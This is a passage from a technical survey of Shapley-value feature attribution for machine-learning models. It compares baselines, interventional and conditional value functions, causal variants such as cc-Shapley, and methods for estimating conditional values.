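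Language models also usually choose words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Suppose there are two symptoms, and the coalition containing only the first scores 0.7 when we calculate the first symptom's attribution but 0.6 when we calculate the second's. These scores should cancel when we add the attributions, but half their difference, 0.05, remains, so efficiency fails. Naudot and colleagues restored efficiency by saving the first answer for each coalition and reusing it, though this hides how much the answers vary. They compared ways of calculating attributions, not ways of replacing words, so their results don't show whether deletion is better than a placeholder.

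### When zero has a physical meaning

Physical simulations show how far two baselines can disagree. *OperatorSHAP* (Stiller, Czaja et al., 2026) explained neural operators, networks that take a physical quantity spread over space and predict another. One problem it covered was Darcy flow, the movement of fluid through a porous material. The input is a map of the material's permeability, and each cell of the map is a feature. Setting a cell to zero makes it impermeable, so the "absent" cell acts as a wall.

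They compared this zero baseline with one that sets absent cells to the average of the same map. Suppose a map has four cells with the values 1, 2, 3 and 6, for a total of 12. When every cell is absent, the zero baseline reduces the total to 0, while the average baseline sets each cell to 3 and keeps the total at 12. In physics, this total can represent a quantity such as the mass of a substance, which a model may depend on. But the average baseline may not keep the total when only some cells are absent. If only the last cell is present, the total becomes 6 + 3 × 3 = 15.

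Stiller and colleagues scored the explanations by adding up the attributions of the cells in a coalition and checking how well the sum predicted the network's output for that coalition, with 1 as a perfect score. For Darcy flow on a grid of 1,024 cells, their method scored 0.95 with the zero baseline and 0.985 with the average baseline. They concluded that the choice of baseline had no meaningful effect on these scores.

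The heatmaps, however, were very different. In reference calculations with 300,000 network runs each, the median correlation between the two maps was −0.24 for Darcy flow and −0.02 for a problem about chemicals spreading through a material. In one Darcy example, the zero baseline concentrated the credit around the explained point, where walls could block the flow, while the average baseline spread it over the whole map.

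Both maps can score well because the test compares each one with outputs calculated under its own baseline. A high score shows that the attributions summarise those outputs accurately, but it doesn't show which baseline to use. Stiller and colleagues recommend using an average as the baseline where zero is physically impossible.

### Reading a heatmap

A SHAP heatmap of a brain scan might show that replacing certain patches with grey lowers the tumour score by 0.3 on average across coalitions. People are likely to shorten this to "the network based its diagnosis on these patches", which is only justified if the grey patches have little effect on the score other than by hiding what was there.

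Covering a few patches that should be irrelevant can show whether the cover itself affects the prediction. If the prediction changes, as in the brain scan example, the heatmap mixes the effect of the covered tissue with the effect of the cover. The prediction for the fully covered image is also useful to check because it is the heatmap's reference prediction.

Another check is to repeat the explanation with different replacements, such as black, white, blur and other images. If a dark region gets no credit with black but a lot with white, the black baseline caused the lack of credit. A region that ranks highly with every replacement is more likely to be something the network uses. Such agreement is still not proof, since every colour that Jain and colleagues tried distorted ResNet's predictions.

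A heatmap can reveal that a network relies on something unexpected, and a direct test can then confirm it. Sturmfels and colleagues trained a network on images of handwritten digits after changing the top left corner of each image so that its brightness indicated the digit. The network was right more than 99 per cent of the time. A heatmap averaged over training images highlighted the corner, while a simple edge detector, which didn't use the network, produced an outline of the digit that looked more convincing. When they removed the corner patch from the test images, the predictions confirmed that the network relied heavily on it.

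## Should absent features be drawn independently or conditionally?

Researchers have disagreed since 2019 about whether to use interventional or conditional value functions. Interventional attributions describe how a model's output changes when someone changes its inputs, while conditional attributions describe how our expectation of the output changes as we learn more about a case. Each suits a different question, but several researchers have argued that only one is a proper explanation.

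Suppose a model predicts a patient's risk from blood pressure, which averages 130, and weight, which averages 80 kilograms. The model adds 0.2 percentage points for each unit of blood pressure above average and 0.3 points for each extra kilogram. Patients with a blood pressure of 150 weigh 86 kilograms on average.

If we set blood pressure to 150 for randomly chosen patients and leave their weights unchanged, the average prediction rises by 4 points. Among patients whose blood pressure really is 150, the average prediction is 5.8 points higher than the average for all patients. The extra 1.8 points arise because these patients are also heavier. The interventional value function uses the 4 and the conditional one uses the 5.8. The dispute is about whether the extra 1.8 points should count towards blood pressure.

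### The case for drawing independently

Janzing and colleagues argue that absent features should not be drawn conditionally on the present ones. They distinguish a patient's actual features from the numbers entered into the model. A patient's blood pressure and weight may affect each other or share a cause, but the entered numbers affect only the model's output, not each other. Overwriting the blood pressure entry leaves the weight entry unchanged.

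If we set the entries in S to x_S, the remaining entries therefore keep their usual distribution:

E[ output | do(X_S = x_S) ] = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ]

The right-hand side is the interventional value function. The absent entries keep their dependence on one another, because the intervention removes only their dependence on the entries we set.

This argument requires no causal knowledge about patients, because the quantity to explain is the program's output, not the patient's health. The calculation is the same whether weight raises blood pressure or a third factor raises both. It is also the same when the predicted outcome causes the features, as in a model that diagnoses a disease from its symptoms. Janzing and colleagues credit most of these ideas to a 2016 paper by Anupam Datta, Shayak Sen and Yair Zick.

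By the same argument, a feature the model ignores should get an attribution of zero. Changing it cannot change the output, so a developer looking for the source of a bad prediction would waste time on it.

Lundberg and Lee treated drawing absent features independently as a convenient approximation to the conditional definition of SHAP. Janzing and colleagues thought this definition was mistaken and that independent drawing gave the correct quantity. They wanted to stop other researchers from "improving" SHAP by estimating the conditional distribution more accurately. Rozenfeld agreed in 2024, calling the conditional approach "fundamentally unsound from a causal perspective".

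Janzing and colleagues also compared the two methods on linear models, where they took the correct attribution to be a feature's weight times its distance from the mean. Two tests used simulated, normally distributed features, three in one and ten in the other, with some weights set to zero. A third used 10,299 rows of smartphone sensor data, and each of its 1,000 runs fitted a linear model to predict one of four randomly chosen features from the other three. Interventional attributions from the SHAP library came closer to the values taken as correct than conditional ones from the R package shapr, especially for features with zero weight.

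But weight times distance from the mean is the interventional attribution of a linear model, so the interventional method could be wrong only through sampling error. The tests therefore measured how far conditional attributions differ from interventional ones, and are not independent evidence for either method.

### The case for drawing conditionally

In *Explaining Individual Predictions When Features Are Dependent*, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) instead wanted v(S) to be as close as possible to the prediction when we know only the features in S. If all we know about a patient is a blood pressure of 150, we should expect a prediction 5.8 points above average, because the patient is probably heavier than average too. An estimate of 4 points ignores this link between blood pressure and weight. More generally, the conditional mean has the smallest expected squared error of any estimate based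 only on the features in S.

Aas and colleagues developed several methods for estimating conditional distributions and compared them with the ordinary, interventional KernelSHAP. In a simulation with a linear model and three normally distributed features, KernelSHAP had larger errors than every conditional method once the correlation between features exceeded 0.05. In a harder simulation with ten features and a model built from decision trees, KernelSHAP had a mean error of 1.18, compared with 0.20 for the best conditional method.

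Here too, the definition of the correct answer determined the result. Aas and colleagues measured errors against the Shapley values of the conditional value function. Janzing and colleagues ran much the same comparison. Both groups used linear models with normally distributed features, and each found that its own preferred method did better.

The earlier model with weights of 0 and 3 shows how this can happen. Its interventional attributions were 0 and 3, and its conditional ones were 1.2 and 1.8. The two methods differ by 1.2 on each feature, which is the error in the conditional attribution by Janzing and colleagues' standard and in the interventional attribution by Aas and colleagues' standard.

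The choice of method can greatly change an explanation in practice. Aas and colleagues also explained a model that predicts mortgage default from 28 features of customers' bank accounts, such as the highest balance over a year. They sorted the features into 12 groups and added up the attributions within each group. For one customer, the same group raised the predicted risk most under the conditional method and lowered it most under KernelSHAP. Nobody knows the right explanation for this customer, so the example doesn't show which method to trust.

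#### Conditional values of an ideal model

Frye and colleagues gave conditional attributions a meaning that doesn't depend on choosing a standard in advance. Suppose a model is ideal, in the sense that its output for each complete input is the true probability of the label y. The conditional value function averages these probabilities over the absent features, given the present ones:

v(S) = Σ p(x_R | x_S) · p(y | x_S, x_R) = p(y | x_S), summing over all values x_R of the absent features

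The result is the true probability of the label given only the features in S. A feature's attribution is its average effect on this probability as we learn the features one by one. If the features are dependent, drawing the absent ones independently would replace p(x_R | x_S) with p(x_R), and the sum would no longer simplify this way.

An ideal model retrained on only the features in S would also output p(y | x_S). So the conditional value function lets us compute from one ideal model the predictions we would otherwise get by training a separate model for every coalition.

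Frye and colleagues checked this on survey data about drug use. They trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to predict whether someone had taken LSD from ten yes-or-no answers about other drugs, and it was right 82.2 per cent of the time. They then trained a separate forest on each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 coalitions of answers and used its accuracy as the coalition's value. The resulting Shapley values measure how much accuracy each answer adds on average. These values agreed with the original forest's conditional attributions, averaged over the data, but not with its interventional attributions.

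Frye and colleagues could estimate the conditional distributions by finding people who had given the same answers, because there were only ten yes-or-no questions. Most neural networks have too many features for this approach. The check also compares averages over many people, so it is weaker evidence about any single explanation.

The ideal-model result implies that the closer a network comes to the ideal, the more its conditional attributions depend on the data alone, which makes them less useful for understanding that particular network. For a poor network, the attributions mix relations in the data with the network's errors.

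#### A network that ignores sex but predicts the same

In another experiment, Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on 13 features from the 1994 US census to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They then trained it further with a penalty whenever switching the person's recorded sex changed the output. The adjusted network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5 per cent of people and was equally accurate.

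The average interventional attribution of sex fell to zero, while the conditional attributions of the two networks were similar. The interventional result correctly shows that the recorded sex no longer affects the output. But an auditor who relied on it might conclude that the adjustment had made the predictions fairer, even though the predictions had hardly changed.

Conditional attribution also has a weakness as evidence of discrimination. If men and women in the data work different hours, sex will get a nonzero conditional attribution even if the network predicts income only from working hours. An auditor can't tell from this number alone whether the network has reconstructed sex from other features or uses a feature that happens to differ between the sexes.

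### True to the model or true to the data?

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen and colleagues argued that neither value function is right in general. They recommended interventional attributions for explaining a particular model and conditional attributions for explaining the process that generated the data, and illustrated the choice with three examples on real datasets.

#### Loan applicants

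The first dataset came from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict whether a borrower would default. To simulate applicants trying to reduce their predicted risk, they ranked each applicant's features by attribution and changed up to ten of them, one after another, to the average value. Following the interventional ranking reduced the predicted log-odds of default far more than following the conditional one.

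For example, a model of the log-odds might have weights of 1, 0 and 3 on three features, each with a mean of 0. The applicant has a value of 1 for every feature. The last two features have a correlation of 0.8, and the first is independent of both.

| Feature | Interventional attribution | Conditional attribution | Fall in log-odds when set to its mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 | 0 | 1.2 | 0 |
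| x3 | 3 | 1.8 | 3 |

Both rankings put x3 first. The interventional ranking has x1 second, and changing it as well brings the total fall to 4. The conditional ranking has x2 second, but the model doesn't use x2, so changing it leaves the total fall at 3.

In a linear model, the interventional attribution always equals the fall in this test. Ranking features from highest to lowest interventional attribution therefore does at least as well as any other ranking, so the result was close to guaranteed. The test does show that conditional attributions can lead an applicant to change features that make no difference.

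It also assumes that an applicant can change one entry without affecting the others. But someone who asks for a smaller loan will also have smaller monthly payments. The interventional attributions correctly predict what happens if the applicant edits the form, although a change in the applicant's life may alter several entries at once.

#### Genes and drug response

To illustrate a question about the data, Chen and colleagues used gene activity measurements from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. They chose 40 of 1,000 genes at random and simulated each patient's response to a drug as the sum of those 40 measurements plus noise, so they knew which genes a good explanation should find.

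Chen and colleagues first trained a Lasso, a linear regression with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights. When several genes are strongly correlated, a Lasso tends to keep one and set the others' weights to zero. They ranked the genes by the average size of their attributions and counted how many of the 40 true genes appeared near the top. Both kinds of attribution did better than a random ranking, and the conditional ranking included more of the true genes than the interventional ranking at every cutoff.

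Suppose genes A and B have identical measurements and only A affects the response. The Lasso may put all the weight on B, since the data can't separate them. The interventional attribution of A is then zero, and a researcher who trusts it will never test A. Conditional attributions divide the credit equally, so the researcher has reason to test both genes in the laboratory and can find out which one affects the response. However, B also gets credit despite having no effect.

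Chen and colleagues then replaced the Lasso with an Elastic Net, which adds a penalty on the squared weights. Splitting a weight of 1 equally between two identical genes reduces this penalty from 1 to 1/2, so the Elastic Net tends to share the weight between them. With interventional attributions, they found more of the true genes using the Elastic Net than using the Lasso, and did about as well as with the Lasso's conditional attributions.

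So the improvement came from sharing credit among correlated genes, which either the model or the value function can do. Changing the model was also much faster. Tuning and fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours on a 2018 MacBook Pro. Chen and colleagues left open which approach would work better for nonlinear models.

#### An unused measurement

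In the third example, conditional Shapley values assigned an attribution to body mass index in a mortality model that had never received it as an input. This is a mistake by the standard of the loan test, because changing someone's recorded body mass index can't change the prediction, but it is useful by the standard of the gene test, because body mass index carries information about the measurements the model uses.

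#### Do these results apply to neural networks?

All three examples used linear models, counting logistic regression as linear on the log-odds scale, which made the comparison cleaner than it would be for a neural network. Chen and colleagues assumed that the features were normally distributed, so they could calculate conditional attributions from the features' means and covariances. Conditional attributions for a neural network require a much fuller estimate of the conditional distributions, and errors in that estimate would affect them. Interventional attributions have a different problem, since they can depend on erratic outputs for inputs that could not occur.

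The reasoning also applies to nonlinear models, because how each value function treats unused features doesn't depend on linearity. Chen and colleagues thought that most people who use SHAP want to explain the model itself and should therefore choose interventional attributions. They also suggested rebuilding models on independent underlying factors, for which the two methods would give the same attributions.

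Sarpong and Commey also treat the two value functions as answers to different questions, one about forcing a feature to take a value and the other about observing that value. They advise stating which function an explanation uses, because a chart of attributions doesn't show it.

### When conditional attributions mislead about the data

Chen and colleagues' compromise relies on conditional attributions being a good guide to the data. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, showed that they can be misleading there too. In one of their examples, a doctor measures a patient's blood glucose to test for diabetes, but the patient has already eaten breakfast. In this invented population, 15 per cent of people have diabetes, and breakfast contains 60 grams of carbohydrate on average, with a standard deviation of 25. Glucose follows the rule

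glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrate + 40 if the person has diabetes + noise

where the noise has a standard deviation of 10. What people eat for breakfast is independent of whether they have diabetes. But once the doctor knows the glucose reading, breakfast matters a great deal. These are the probabilities of diabetes for patients with a reading of 130:

| Carbohydrate at breakfast | Probability of diabetes |
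|---|---|
| 30 g | 97% |
| 60 g | 21% |
| 90 g | 0.2% |

A large breakfast explains the high glucose reading, which leaves less reason to suspect diabetes. Glucose is a collider, a variable that two others both affect. Breakfast and diabetes are unrelated in the population, but they become associated among people with the same glucose reading, an effect called collider bias.

Suppose an ideal model makes the prediction for the patient who ate 90 grams and has a glucose reading of 130. Without any information, the expected probability of diabetes is 15 per cent. Knowing only what the patient ate leaves it at 15, knowing only the glucose reading raises it to 17.7, and knowing both reduces it to 0.2. Breakfast therefore contributes 0 if it enters first and −17.5 points if it enters second, which averages to a conditional attribution of about −9. The same calculation gives glucose about −6.

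Martin and Haufe found the same pattern across their simulated patients, with larger breakfasts getting negative attributions. The attributions are correct about prediction, since knowing what the patient ate helps the doctor interpret the reading. But they are misleading if a reader takes the sign as the direction of a link between breakfast and diabetes, because that reader might conclude that a big breakfast protects against the disease.

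For the same patient and model, the interventional attributions are about −22 for breakfast and +7 for glucose. They correctly reflect that the model lowers its output for larger breakfasts, but they are no better than conditional attributions as a guide to what causes or accompanies diabetes.

In another simulated example, conditional attributions reversed a real effect. Martin and Haufe constructed the data so that the risk of diabetes rises from 12 per cent at a body mass index of 25 to 27 per cent at 35. The model also used two measures of blood sugar, which both diabetes and body mass index affect. A high body mass index raised the expected risk when it was added first, but its overall attribution was negative because it also explained part of the high sugar readings, and this outweighed the increase.

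#### cc-Shapley

Martin and Haufe's remedy, cc-Shapley, is short for causal context Shapley. It treats the feature of interest as something we observe, but treats the other features in the coalition as values that someone has set. If Y is the actual outcome, feature i's contribution to a coalition S is

E[ Y | xᵢ, do(X_S = x_S) ] − E[ Y | do(X_S = x_S) ]

If a doctor set a patient's glucose to 130 with a drip, the reading would tell us nothing about breakfast or diabetes. The two would stay independent, so breakfast would contribute nothing. These are the attributions for the patient with the large breakfast, in percentage points:

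| Method | Breakfast | Glucose | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | −9 | −6 | −15 |
| Interventional | −22 | +7 | −15 |
| cc-Shapley | 0 | −6 | −6 |

The cc-Shapley attributions no longer add up to the difference between the prediction and the average. Martin and Haufe accept this loss of efficiency, because they treat the feature of interest differently from the rest of the coalition. Breakfast still affects the result, but only as context for interpreting the glucose reading, and cc-Shapley attributes that effect to glucose.

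cc-Shapley accounts for features that are informative only in combination. Measuring each feature's association with the outcome separately would be a simpler way to avoid collider bias, but it would miss these features.

Martin and Haufe tested the idea on 3,000 randomly generated linear systems, each with eight features and a target. They inferred the causal relations from the simulated data with an algorithm suited to such systems. They compared one feature's regression weight when it was the only predictor with its weight when they added a second feature. If the second feature acted mainly as a collider, observing it often changed the weight a lot, while setting it by intervention left the weight almost unchanged.

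Another test used real protein measurements from cells and a published diagram of how the proteins affect one another. The protein PKC had a slight positive association with the target protein by itself. Its conditional attributions were mixed or even negative, while its cc-Shapley attributions stayed slightly positive. Collider bias would explain this, but there was no independent measure of the correct attributions.

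cc-Shapley requires a correct causal diagram that includes every common cause, as well as fitting two models for each feature and coalition. It isn't directly suitable for images, because a pixel has no fixed meaning from one picture to the next. It also explains the real-world outcome rather than a particular network's output, so it can't replace interventional attributions for debugging.

The gene experiment largely avoided collider bias, the problem that cc-Shapley addresses, because Chen and colleagues simulated the drug response as an effect of the genes. Collider bias arises most naturally when some features are effects of the outcome, as symptoms are of a disease. A researcher looking for the causes of a disease among its symptoms and test results would therefore have less reason to trust conditional attributions.

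#### Interventions in the world

Two other methods also use causal diagrams, but they apply interventions to every feature in the coalition. Causal Shapley values, from Heskes and colleagues, explain the model's output after a change in the world, whereas the interventional value function changes only the model's inputs. Setting the season to winter would make low temperatures more likely, but setting the temperature would not change the season. Heskes and colleagues reject the separation between features and model inputs because it gives no credit to a root cause, such as a genetic marker, that acts only through other features. do-Shapley values, which Yonghan Jung and colleagues introduced in 2022, explain the actual outcome instead of the model's output. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (Parafita, Garriga and colleagues, 2025) illustrates them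 with a model of salaries based on age, education and seniority. Giving someone a degree may change their seniority but can't change their age, so do-Shapley adjusts only seniority. The interventional value function adjusts neither, and the conditional one adjusts both. Causal Shapley and do-Shapley values answer a different question from cc-Shapley. In the breakfast example, Martin and Haufe found that causal Shapley values still give large breakfasts a negative attribution, because the model uses them that way. do-Shapley gives both breakfast and glucose zero, because changing neither would change whether the patient has diabetes. That is the right answer for someone who wants to prevent the disease, but it doesn't help a doctor diagnose it.

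## Can Shapley values be computed without impossible inputs?

One way to avoid impossible inputs is to estimate the conditional value function, which averages the network's output only over inputs that could occur. This function is difficult to estimate, so some researchers have instead designed new value functions that leave out impossible inputs or give them little weight.

### Too few matching cases

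To calculate E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ], we need to know how the absent features are distributed among inputs that share the values x_S. With n features there are 2ⁿ coalitions, each with its own conditional distribution. For 20 features, that makes about a million distributions for one prediction, and a prediction for a different input needs a new set. KernelSHAP samples the coalitions, but each sampled coalition still needs its own distribution.

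The obvious estimate is the average of the network's outputs for the training rows that match x_S exactly. This worked for Frye and colleagues' drug-use survey, which had only ten yes-or-no questions, but it rarely works for measurements. *Error Analysis of Shapley Value-Based Model Explanations* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a bank customer with a credit score of 3.879 and an income of $112,643, a combination that probably no other customer of the bank has.

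Exact matching can then give badly wrong attributions. In another of their examples, the model is f = 10·x2, the two features are independent with means of 0, and the data have 100 rows. The explained input is (5, 1), and it is the only row with x1 equal to 5 or close to it, so the estimate of v({1}) is 10, although the true value is 0. Each feature gets an attribution of about 5, when x1 should get 0 and x2 should get 10. If every value in the explained input is unique in the data, every coalition except the empty one gets the value f(x), and all features get equal attributions regardless of the model.

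We can use rows that don't match exactly if we assume something about how the features are related. Zhao and colleagues call the error from having too few rows "observation bias" and the error from wrong assumptions "structural bias". Stronger assumptions usually reduce observation bias but can increase structural bias, and collecting more data reduces only observation bias. The interventional value function is an extreme case, because its independence assumption keeps observation bias low but can cause large structural bias when the features are dependent.

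### Drawing the absent features

Aas and colleagues developed three kinds of estimate. The one with the strongest assumption treats the features as jointly normal. It calculates the features' means μ and covariances Σ from the training data. For each coalition, a standard formula then gives the distribution of the absent features R:

mean = μ_R + Σ_RS Σ_SS⁻¹ (x_S − μ_S)

covariance = Σ_RR − Σ_RS Σ_SS⁻¹ Σ_SR

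The last steps are to draw values for R from this distribution, combine them with x_S, run the network on each combined input and average the outputs.

In the earlier example, suppose blood pressure has a standard deviation of 20, weight has a standard deviation of 15 kilograms, and their correlation is 0.4. If the coalition contains only blood pressure, with a value of 150, the method draws weights from a normal distribution with a mean of 86 kilograms and a standard deviation of 13.7.

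Many features are far from normally distributed. Incomes, for example, have a long upper tail, and a normal distribution fitted to them could produce negative incomes. A Gaussian copula handles this by assuming normality only for the way features vary together. It replaces each value with the point on a standard normal curve that has the same percentile, so an income at the 84th percentile becomes a score of about 1. If the scores for income and savings have a correlation of 0.5, the method then draws a savings score from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.87. It converts that score back to an amount of savings, so a score of 0.5 becomes the savings at the 69th percentile of the data. Each feature keeps its own distribution, but the assumption about how features vary together can still be wrong, for example if two features are closely linked at low values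 and barely linked at high ones.

The empirical method makes the weakest assumption of the three, that similar rows are informative. It weights each training row by how close its values on S are to x_S, and fills in the absent features from the rows with high weights. The user chooses how quickly the weights fall with distance. If they hardly fall, all rows count equally and the result is the interventional value. If they fall steeply, only exact matches count, and the problem with the input (5, 1) returns. Large coalitions are particularly difficult because few rows are close to the explained input on many features at once.

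#### A generative model

Frye and colleagues trained neural networks, in the form of a variational autoencoder, to generate the absent features. An encoder compresses an input into a few hidden variables, and a decoder reconstructs the input from them. They added a second encoder that receives only the features in a coalition, with the absent ones set to −1 because that value never occurs in the data. During training, this masked encoder learns to give nearly the same distribution over the hidden variables as the first encoder, which receives every feature.

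To estimate v(S), the method passes x_S to the masked encoder, which gives a distribution over the hidden variables. The method draws from that distribution, and the decoder turns each draw into a complete input. The network being explained then runs on these inputs, and its average output is the estimate. One generative model covers all coalitions and can help explain any number of networks trained on the same data.

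However, the decoder generates the present features as well as the absent ones. Yeh and colleagues pointed out that its samples need not have the values x_S that they are supposed to share. If the patient whose prediction is being explained has a blood pressure of 150, some generated patients may have one of 147.

### Training a network to predict the average

Frye and colleagues' other method skips the conditional distribution and learns the value function directly. It trains a second network g, called a surrogate, which takes an input with some features masked and returns an estimate of v(S). Training repeats these steps:

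1. Take a real row x and run the original network on it to get f(x).
2. Draw a random coalition S, using the Shapley formula's weights.
3. Mask the features outside S and run the surrogate to get g(x_S).
4. Adjust the surrogate to reduce the squared error (f(x) − g(x_S))².

The surrogate can't know f(x) exactly, because it doesn't see the masked features. Consider all the rows that share the values x_S. They look identical to the surrogate, so it has to give them all the same output, c. Their expected squared error is

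E[ (f(X) − c)² | X_S = x_S ] = Var( f(X) | X_S = x_S ) + ( E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ] − c )²

The variance doesn't depend on c, and the last term reaches its minimum of zero when c = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ], so the best output is the conditional value. Training averages the error over many coalitions and rows, but a sufficiently flexible surrogate can produce a different output for each masked input, so the same result holds for every one.

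The three-row example from the first section shows this, with rows (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) and the model f = x1·x2. If the surrogate is given only x2 = 1, the row could be (0, 1), where the model outputs 0, or (1, 1), where it outputs 1. If the surrogate outputs c, its squared error summed over these two rows is c² + (1 − c)². This is smallest at c = 1/2, the conditional value of the coalition {2}. The average squared error is then 1/4, and further training cannot reduce it.

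The original network runs only on complete, real inputs, and the surrogate handles the masked ones. Because the surrogate is trained on masked inputs, it can learn to treat a black patch as missing information. Two later methods, FastSHAP and ViT Shapley, also train a surrogate on masked inputs, then train another network to produce all the attributions in a single run.

The derivation assumes unlimited data. Yeh and colleagues proved that, on a finite training set, the surrogate with the lowest possible training error reproduces the exact-matching averages. A large surrogate trained for too long could memorise rare rows and repeat the mistake from the (5, 1) example. Developers can limit this by restricting the surrogate's size or training and checking its error on held-out data, as Frye and colleagues did.

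A low average error doesn't rule out mistakes on rare inputs. Zhao and colleagues added a column of pure noise to two datasets, one on bike rentals and one on incomes. The noise was around 0 in 99.9 per cent of rows and around 10 in the rest. The training sets had 15,379 and 32,561 rows, so each should have contained at most a few dozen values near 10. For cases with noise around 10, the surrogate gave the noise column large attributions.

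### Accuracy and cost

Outside simulations, nobody knows the true conditional values. Frye and colleagues therefore measured the average squared difference between the full prediction f(x) and the estimate of v(S) on held-out data. The true conditional values give the lowest possible average, which is above zero, by the same argument as for the surrogate. Researchers can use this measure to compare estimates of conditional values, but not to show that conditional values are the right ones to use.

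| Dataset | Interventional | Generative model | Surrogate | Exact matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use | 0.0634 | 0.0536 | 0.0441 | 0.0436 |
| Abalone | 0.0647 | 0.0293 | 0.0200 | – |
| Census income | 0.0344 | 0.0300 | 0.0250 | – |
| Handwritten digits | 0.0448 | 0.0257 | 0.0121 | – |

The explained model was a random forest for the drug use dataset and a neural network for the other three. The surrogate had the lowest error of the trained methods on all four datasets, and came close to the best possible score on the drug data. It also varied less when retrained, and needed about a tenth as many model runs as the generative model for the same precision. Its main disadvantage is that each new network needs a new surrogate.

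For the handwritten digits, the conditional heatmaps showed the pen strokes clearly, while the interventional ones were fainter and more spread out. The clearer heatmaps aren't necessarily more accurate, but Frye and colleagues found a likely reason for the difference. With splices, adding a pixel changed the output much only when most of the digit was already in place, whereas far fewer pixels were enough with conditional values.

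Frye and colleagues also tested TreeSHAP, a fast method for models built from decision trees, with a setting that follows the paths through each tree. On the drug data, the results were closer to interventional attributions than to conditional ones, although some users take them for conditional. One reason, Zhao and colleagues explain, is that if a tree splits only at x1 = 10, the method estimates the average output for x1 = 8 by averaging over every case with x1 below 10.

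#### A foundation model for tables

Instead of using a single surrogate, one can train a separate regression model for each coalition S to predict f(x) from the features in S alone. An earlier comparison study found that this usually gave the most accurate estimates, but it is slow because even ten features require about a thousand models. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (Olsen and Christensen, 2026) avoids the repeated training by using TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on more than 100 million synthetic datasets. TabPFN takes a table of examples with known answers and predicts the answers for new rows in a single run. For each coalition, Olsen and Christensen gave it only the columns in S, with the explained model's outputs as the known answers.

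They compared it with other methods on real datasets, using a version of Frye and colleagues' error measure. These are some of the results, where lower is better:

| Dataset | Features | Interventional | Generative model | Random forest per coalition | TabPFN per coalition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone | 7 | 8.68 | 1.18 | 1.24 | 1.14 |
| Diabetes | 10 | 0.196 | 0.128 | 0.143 | 0.125–0.126 |
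| Wine | 11 | 0.145 | 0.093 | 0.071 | 0.129–0.145 |
| Adult income | 14 | 0.041 | 0.027 | 0.027 | 0.029–0.030 |

TabPFN did best on the first two datasets, where the explained models were smooth. On Wine, the explained model was a random forest, whose output changes in jumps, and most versions of TabPFN were hardly better than the interventional calculation. The paper's summary, that TabPFN is at worst "only marginally worse than the best method", is therefore too favourable. Olsen and Christensen advise using an estimator that resembles the explained model. None of the explained models was a neural network, but the one for Abalone adds up smooth functions of weighted sums, much as a network with one hidden layer does. TabPFN therefore looks promising for smooth networks with few features.

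TabPFN was much faster. On a version of the Abalone data with eight features, it took about 4 minutes and the generative model about 12 hours, although TabPFN ran on a graphics card and the generative model on an ordinary processor. On the income data, TabPFN took three days in its slower setting, compared with 35 days for a tree-based method. The three-day run covered 162 people and all 16,384 coalitions of the 14 features. Six more features would multiply the number of coalitions by 64, so data with many features would still require sampling coalitions.

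Olsen and Christensen also tried TabPFN as a single surrogate for all coalitions. It performed poorly when they only marked the absent features as missing, probably because its training included few tables with entire columns missing. It improved when they included masked rows among its examples, but estimating each coalition separately was still better overall.

In their simulations, the methods that assumed a normal or nearly normal distribution were the most accurate when the features were jointly normal, but they did notably worse when the distribution was skewed.

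### How uncertain are the estimates?

A conditional attribution inherits errors from the estimated distribution, and most methods don't indicate how large these errors are. Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, developed confidence intervals for a related quantity, a feature's importance over the whole population. This importance is how much knowing the feature reduces the squared difference between the full prediction and v(S), averaged over coalitions with the Shapley weights. For a linear model whose features are independent with variances of 1, a feature's importance is the square of its coefficient.

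The calculation splits the data into three parts, estimates a Gaussian copula on two of them, and calculates the importance for each row of the third. It does this three times, leaving out a different part each time. The estimate is the average over all rows, and the variation between rows determines the width of the interval.

Random draws would normally bias the squared difference upwards, because errors in the estimate of v(S) add to the square whether they are positive or negative. Gnasso therefore splits the draws into two batches with averages a and b, and uses (f(x) − a)(f(x) − b) instead of the square. The errors in a and b are independent, so they cancel on average.

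In simulations with 500 rows and five independent features, the 95 per cent intervals contained the true importance 91 to 96 per cent of the time. When x1 and x2 were correlated, the results were:

| Correlation of x1 and x2 | Coverage for x1 | Coverage for x2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 95% |
| 0.3 | 97% | 90% |
| 0.6 | 93% | 78% |
| 0.9 | 73% | 68% |

Each figure comes from 60 simulated datasets, so differences of a few points could be chance. The drop at a correlation of 0.9 is much larger, and more data didn't fix it. The intervals are therefore least reliable for strongly correlated features, which are the main reason to use conditional values. Gnasso recommends reporting one importance for the group when features have a correlation of about 0.9 or more.

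Wrong assumptions also reduced coverage, which fell to 80 and 88 per cent when two features were linked mainly at low values, a pattern a Gaussian copula can't represent. An interval for a single person's attribution would be harder to construct because it would have to rely on the few rows near that person.

### Changing the value function

The other approach is to stay close to the interventional calculation but ignore impossible inputs. Any method that does this must give up either efficiency or the guarantee that an unused feature gets zero. Take two binary features that are always equal, and compare the models f = x1 and f = x2. They differ only on the impossible inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0), so a method that ignores those inputs must give both models the same attributions. If unused features must get zero, x2 gets zero in the first model and x1 gets zero in the second, so both attributions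 are zero in both models. But efficiency requires the attributions for the input (1, 1) to add up to 1/2.

#### ManifoldShap

Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, proposed a method called ManifoldShap, which makes the same splices as the interventional calculation but discards those outside a chosen region Z:

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) | (x_S, X_R) lies in Z ]

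Z should contain the realistic inputs. It can be the set of inputs whose probability density is above some threshold, or the smallest region that holds, say, 99.9 per cent of the data. A classifier trained to tell real rows from artificially altered ones can also define Z. In practice, the method runs the network on splices as usual and averages the outputs only for those the classifier classifies as real.

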